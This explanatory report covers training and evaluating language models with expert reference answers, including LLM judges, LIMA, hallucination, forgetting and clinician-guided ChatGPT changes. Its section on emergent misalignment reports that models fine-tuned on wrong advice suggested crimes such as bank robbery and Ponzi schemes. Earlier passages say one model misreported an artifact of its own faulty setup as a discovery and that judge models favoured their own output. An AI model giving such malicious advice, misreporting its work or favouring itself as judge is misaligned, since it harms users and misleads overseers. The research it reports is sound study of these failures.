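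In other cases, a judge can compare the answer directly with a reference. *InclusionMed* includes 312 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital whose published reports give the final diagnosis. GPT-6.1 Sol, acting as judge, grades an answer "perfect" only if the main diagnosis matches and the case supports every additional diagnosis. The answer doesn't have to match the report's wording, so a model isn't penalised for explaining the diagnosis better than the report did. One weakness is that GPT-6.1 Sol is also one of the models *InclusionMed* ranks, although a fixed diagnosis leaves it less room to favour its own style.

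These are tests, but a developer can use similar scores as training rewards. How long those scores remain useful depends on the comparison. If the judge asks whether an answer is at least as good as the professional's, as in the Remote Labor Index, the model can surpass the reference. But once the model wins nearly every time, the verdicts provide little information, and the developer needs a harder reference.

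### Can experts judge what they could not write?

All of these alternatives assume that experts can recognise an answer better than their own. HealthBench Professional provides some evidence that they can. Physicians wrote the criteria, and answers by other physicians scored poorly against them. Doctors could apparently describe a better answer than doctors typically wrote, even when given unlimited time. But some criteria may have required more than a good answer needs.

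Judgment doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose an expert picks the best of several drafts, and that both the drafts' true quality and the expert's impressions follow bell curves. The expected quality of the chosen draft is

average quality + ρ × m × s

where s is the standard deviation of the drafts' quality, m depends on the number of drafts (0.85 for three), and ρ is the correlation between the expert's impressions and true quality. The expert's own writing ability doesn't appear in the formula. At a ρ of 0.5, choosing among three drafts gains 0.42 standard deviations, and the developer can repeat the process after training.

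Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 for the three psychiatrists who disagreed so much about chatbot replies. The correlation between one rating and the experts' shared view is roughly the square root of reliability, so ρ would be between 0.30 and 0.55, and the gain between 0.25 and 0.46 standard deviations. That is a decent gain from unreliable raters, but only if their shared view is right.

A good answer is also harder to recognise when its faults are well hidden. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, most of the physicians missed the errors in fluent drafts, and anchoring makes this worse. Using a model as the judge is also risky, because the models in Epoch's tests ranked their own output above better work by people.

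Experts judge an answer better when they have something besides the answer to check. The diagnoses in the Massachusetts General Hospital cases drew on pathology findings and expert discussion that the models weren't given, so a doctor can use those diagnoses to grade an answer they couldn't have written from the information the models had. When GPT-6 Astra wrongly reported the effect of its own faulty setup as a discovery, a reviewer with only the write-up might have accepted it. Access to the experiment's settings would have given the reviewer a much better chance of finding the limit that caused the empty answers.

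## How does a set of reference answers change an assistant's behaviour?

Training on a reference set of about a thousand good answers can change a model's tone, answer length and format, and teach it when to refuse a request or refer someone to a professional. It has much less effect on what the model knows or how well it reasons. This training can also have unintended effects, such as more invented facts, weaker skills in other subjects and, if enough of the answers are wrong, malicious advice on unrelated topics.

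### LIMA and its thousand examples

The idea that a small set is enough comes mainly from an experiment at Meta. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a pretrained Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, using only SFT. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and drew the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They chose varied prompts but kept the style of the answers uniform.

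Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same Llama model that had been trained on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues explained this with the "superficial alignment hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with people. Consistent with this, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though only 13 of its 1,000 training examples showed an assistant declining all or part of a harmful request. It was less reliable when the user had bad intentions (six safe responses out of ten), especially if the prompt only implied them. LIMA could also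 hold a conversation without having trained on one, and adding 30 example dialogues made it much better at this.

In experiments with a smaller Llama model, the quality and variety of the examples mattered more than their number. A model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality and style scored half a point higher, on a six-point scale, than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. Training on varied Stack Exchange questions also produced better results than training on wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something.

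All these results depend on which answers people or another model preferred, and such judges can overlook factual errors.

### Format improves before reasoning does

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on questions with checkable answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and others on 1,000 examples of a particular task, then had GPT-4o choose between their answers.

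| | LIMA examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| School mathematics, preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions that need several facts, correct | 21% | 36% |
| Questions that need several facts, preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics questions, the judge almost always preferred the model that was usually wrong, apparently because its answers read more like a chatbot's. A developer who used such preferences to evaluate a set of reference answers could conclude that the set had improved the model's mathematics when it had only changed the style of its answers.

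Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Format errors mostly stopped falling after 100 task examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task, so each further gain of the same size needed more examples than the last.

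It is less clear whether the extra examples taught new abilities or drew out existing ones. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, avoid the distinction by measuring how much information a model needs in order to do a task well. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

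The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers look for the shortest programs they can find.

A little information can bring out much of what a pretrained model can do, but reaching the model's best performance can take far more. Before any adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 3% and 30% of a set of school mathematics problems. Adapting the largest, Olmo3 32B, with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised its score to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. But a smaller model, SmolLM3 3B, needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score on the same problems.

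Most developers who collect expert answers start from an assistant that has already had a lot of further training. For such models, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference, perhaps partly because the models' earlier training included examples from the same tests. The shortest useful programs were prompts with instructions and a few examples. A developer who only wants shorter answers or a warmer tone could therefore try describing the change in a prompt before paying experts for a thousand answers.

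For reasoning, a small set of reference answers may be most useful as preparation for reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found that minimal examples of the right form were enough to prepare a 1-billion-parameter model for this training, which then improved its reasoning.

### How clinicians helped change ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update, released on 3 October 2025, that used expert answers to change how ChatGPT talks to people in mental distress. According to OpenAI's main account of the work, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed in at least one of four ways: they wrote ideal responses, analysed the model's responses, rated their safety or gave general advice.

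The desired changes were mostly about manner and when to refer someone to other help. In one example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The new model thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them rather than replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. In another, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model says that nothing can steal thoughts, acknowledges the fear, suggests ways to calm down and encourages the user to contact a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. The earlier model presumably had the knowledge to write both replies, so this is the kind of change that LIMA suggests a small reference set can make.

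OpenAI reported three kinds of result:

| Type of conversation | Fall in faulty responses in recent use | Fall in undesired responses, judged by clinicians | Responses that met the guidelines in an automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

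The columns aren't directly comparable because clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. The tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so their failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The automated test measured whether responses followed the detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour that OpenAI had used to teach the model. Its results show that the model learned the guides, but they don't show whether users were better off.

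The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would be due to chance, and how much depends on the share of responses they approved. If they approved half, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they approved 80%, more of the agreement would be due to chance, and κ would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

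The effect of the clinicians' written answers can't be separated from the rest of the update. OpenAI doesn't say how many answers they wrote or whether the model trained on them directly. It also revised its published rules for model behaviour, expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and redirected sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The product changes could have affected the results in everyday use. The clinicians' comparison and the automated test avoid some of this problem, but the model they tested still reflected all the changes to its training. To measure the effect of the written answers, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical copies of the model, one with the answers and one without.

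### Teaching facts the model doesn't know

Reference answers often contain facts the model lacks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others had suspected that training on such answers teaches a model to make things up, because it learns to state things it has no basis for. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, using short factual questions such as "Who founded Science of Mind?"

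The researchers first checked what the model already knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, each time recording the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized sets of facts from each category of prior knowledge and tested the copies on other questions.

| Facts in the training set | How the model answered them before training | Accuracy, stopping at the best point | Accuracy after 50 epochs |
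|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Right only in some random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | All of the above | 43.5% | 41.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so the unknown facts reduced its accuracy mostly late in training. After 50 epochs on unknown facts, it got only 56% of the highly known test questions right, compared with 96% when training stopped early. Its accuracy fell even though the new facts didn't contradict the old ones. The model seems to have learned a habit of answering without relying on what it knew, and the habit carried over to types of question that weren't in the training set.

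Across their experiments with mixed training sets, Gekhman and colleagues could predict test accuracy fairly well from

36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K and U are the known and unknown facts the model had learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half of the set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half scores about 40.6%. Learning the other half as well lowers this to 36.4%.

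Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoids most of the harm. The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the facts were unknown, the model trained this way answered only 59% of test questions but got 62% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, while wrong ones fell from 57% to 22%. For questions about drug doses, that reduction in wrong answers is probably worth losing some correct ones.

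Corrections tend to concern the facts that a model is least likely to state correctly. In the paracetamol example, the model gives the "4" a probability of 20% and the "8" 70%, so the right dose counts as weakly known unless another wording of the prompt makes it the most likely answer. The right dose of a rare drug may be unknown. A reference set made up only of corrected errors would therefore over-represent weakly known and unknown facts, the two categories that worked worst. The natural mixture did about as well as the best category when training stopped early.

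The experiment used one model and answers of a few words, so the exact numbers won't apply to long answers, but later research is consistent with its findings. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned names became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Gekhman and colleagues note that when Meta trained Llama 3, it took account of this research by matching the examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

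### Losing other skills

Fine-tuning on one subject can make a model worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model dozens of times with different settings and tested it on unrelated skills, such as programming and common sense. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the model had usually lost more of its old skills with SFT.

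The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its original answers to the new task's prompts. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts:

Σ π₀(y | x) × log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the fine-tuned one, and the sum is over all possible answers y. Suppose a model has two equally correct ways to answer a question and uses the first 90% of the time. If the reference answers always use the second and training reverses the proportions, the divergence is about 1.76. If the model had kept its original proportions, the divergence would be zero and the answers would be just as correct.

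Shenfeld and colleagues checked this explanation by training a small image network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. The network could output any digit of the same parity as the one in the image, so many different sets of labels were correct. SFT made the network forget more of an earlier task (recognising clothes) than reinforcement learning did when the correct labels were chosen arbitrarily, but less when they were the ones closest to what the network already tended to output. In another test, SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. The choice of target answers therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

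They also tested a method that samples answers from the model throughout training and trains only on the correct ones. It preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning did, so preserving them didn't depend on learning from mistakes. This is encouraging for a developer who keeps accepted drafts to train on, although drafts collected once, before training, become less typical of the model as it changes.

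Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute this explanation in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, arguing that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from settings chosen only for the best score on the new task. They repeated experiments from two studies that had favoured on-policy training, but used a lower learning rate (smaller changes to the model at each step) and smaller batches of examples. In a tool-use experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points on the old ones. In another experiment, SFT matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

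Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method that can use reference answers. The model answers a prompt, and a second copy of the model receives both the prompt and the reference answer. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's at each token of the model's answer. This method worked across a wider range of settings than SFT, but it also caused severe forgetting when the settings were too aggressive.

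These results weaken the claim that a model must train on its own answers to keep its skills. They don't necessarily contradict the link with KL divergence, because small steps also tend to keep a model close to where it started. Either way, a developer should test old skills as well as new ones before choosing a training run.

Forgetting also depends on how well the reference answers suit the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes SFT on answers from a large Qwen model. After this training, a Gemma model lost ability on many more tasks than a smaller Qwen model did. The smaller Qwen model even scored higher on a hard science benchmark than the models trained with reinforcement learning. An expert's edit of the model's own draft should suit the model better than an answer written from scratch, and so cause less forgetting, though neither study tested expert edits.

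*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most of the damage to tokens where the model gives one continuation a high probability and the reference answer has another. Leaving these tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on its benchmarks. But this method would also leave out a correction like the pharmacist's "4" if the model gave the "8" a 95% probability. A developer who knew which changes the pharmacist considered essential could keep those and leave out conflicts that were only about wording.

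### When training on one subject changes conduct in others

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws made it give malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set.

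Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the sets of correct answers did. After training on bad advice about cars, one copy suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Wrong answers therefore seem to teach the model to act like the kind of character who would give them.

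Other researchers have since produced the effect in other models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27% of unrelated prompts after training on bad medical advice, 35% after bad financial advice and 27% after bad advice on sport. Misalignment spreads unevenly across questions, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found signs that a model's internal state before the narrow training can help predict which questions will get misaligned answers.

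Training on wrong answers can make a model misbehave even when the answers are harmless. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on incorrect answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules. The less the model had believed the answers before training, the worse it behaved afterwards. After training on mildly wrong mathematics answers, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most absurd ones. The trained model gave wrong answers to mathematics questions but still favoured the right ones in multiple-choice tests.

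In OpenAI's experiments, by contrast, training on subtly wrong advice had caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. This may be partly because the scoring didn't count absurd or satirical replies as misaligned, and the models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of them.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then trained the model on two sets of false answers about 12 recent events. One set only asserted each false outcome, while the other described a coherent world in which it was true. For 11 of the 12 events, the coherent answers caused less misalignment, apparently because the model came to treat them as true. A standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of either set.

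The researchers argue that a true correction could have the same effect if the model firmly believes the opposite. They didn't test this directly, because the model already believed the true facts in their experiments. If they are right, an expert who corrects such a belief should include the reason. The pharmacist could write that the limit is 4 grams because larger amounts can damage the liver.

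Ordinary expert mistakes are less worrying than these experiments might suggest. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the outcome depended on the share that was incorrect. Human-written text caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent. About 200 good examples were also enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

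### What to include in the set

Small reference sets are useful because their effects spread to prompts outside the set, as those of LIMA's 13 refusals did. The prompts therefore have to show where a behaviour should stop as well as where it applies. OpenAI estimates that only about 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A reference set for these emergencies needs a far higher proportion of them, but if it contains nothing else, the model could learn to send anyone who had a bad day to a crisis line. Adding prompts about ordinary sadness, with ordinary replies, would reduce this risk.

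A model also can't learn to recognise danger that builds up gradually from single messages. In a later safety update, OpenAI worked on recognising this kind of risk from cues that may be subtle. To teach this with reference answers, experts would need to read and answer whole conversations.

The experts' school of practice matters as much as the prompts. The clinicians who worked with OpenAI came from a network whose members have practised in 60 countries, but the company doesn't say how many came from each country or which approaches to therapy they followed. Suppose a developer hires the three psychiatrists who disagreed so much about chatbot replies. If all three answer every prompt, the assistant learns a mixture of their approaches and may be directive with one user and cautious with the next. If each covers a different topic, the assistant will follow one psychiatrist's views on suicide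 and another's on ADHD.

A shared guide would make the answers more uniform. In LIMA's early tests, a consistent format generally improved the model. But a uniform format is easier to justify than a uniform position on a question that divides the profession. Recording who wrote each answer at least lets a developer check later whether one person's habits dominate.

Developers also have to decide whether to train on drafts that needed no correction. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 1,000 drafts about medicines, approves 900 and adds a liver warning to the other 100. If the developer trains only on those 100, every example contains a liver warning, and the model may start adding one to answers about eye drops. If the developer includes the 900 approved drafts, the model can learn which medicines need the warning. The approved drafts also contain facts that the model mostly knows, in wording close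 to its own, so including them should make the model less likely to invent facts or forget what it has already learned.

However, these 900 drafts can outweigh the corrections, since most of the training signal would then come from text the model already writes. A developer might include only some of the drafts or give the corrections more weight. The experiments on invention and forgetting support keeping good drafts but don't show which proportion is best.

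### Using reference answers to make more data

A thousand answers can't cover everything users ask, so some developers use a reference set as a pattern for more examples. Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, did this with the LIMA set. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to produce 10,000 new examples called REFED:

1. The model reads a reference prompt and answer and describes what makes each of them good, along with anything that could be better.
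2. It writes new prompts on similar subjects, or prompts that require similar skills.
3. It answers each new prompt, then revises the answer using whatever parts of the feedback on the reference answer are relevant.

The model might infer from the revised paracetamol answer that a good reply gives a daily maximum, lists who should ask a doctor first and mentions other products with the same ingredient. It could then apply these points to a draft about ibuprofen.

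Mehri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on several versions of the data. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred Llama's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks, the first of which adjusts for answer length.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 21.3% |
| The LIMA examples themselves | 32.5% | 29.2% |
| New prompts, answers not revised | 39.0% | 29.8% |
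| New prompts, separate feedback on each answer | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| New prompts, feedback from the reference answers (REFED) | 44.0% | 35.9% |

Feedback from the reference answers worked at least as well as separate feedback on each new answer. Its lead on AlpacaEval was within the margin of error, but its lead on Arena-Hard was larger. It required 1,000 rounds of feedback instead of 11,000, and the whole dataset cost less than $20 to generate. Much of the gain over the LIMA examples may come from having ten times as many answers, all written by GPT-4o mini.

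More data didn't help when the answers were worse. The same Llama model's AlpacaEval score fell from 22.9% to 10.8% after training on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and to 13.6% when it was trained instead on 208,000 examples from another collection. This is consistent with the quality of reference answers limiting what a model can gain by imitating them. Training on only the roughly 4,000 REFED examples in which a judge had preferred the revised answer to the first attempt produced a score of 42.6%, nearly as high as training on all 10,000.

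REFED mainly passes on the qualities of good answers to new ones, whose facts still come from the model that writes them. A pharmacist's answer about paracetamol can prompt GPT-4o mini to state a maximum dose of ibuprofen, but it can't ensure that the number is right. The benchmarks might not reveal such a mistake, because they use another model to judge how well a model follows general instructions. For medical answers, an expert would still need to check at least a sample of the new data. Mehri and colleagues also warn that flaws in the original set can affect everything made from it, and that the new examples probably become repetitive if a developer makes too many from the same thousand.
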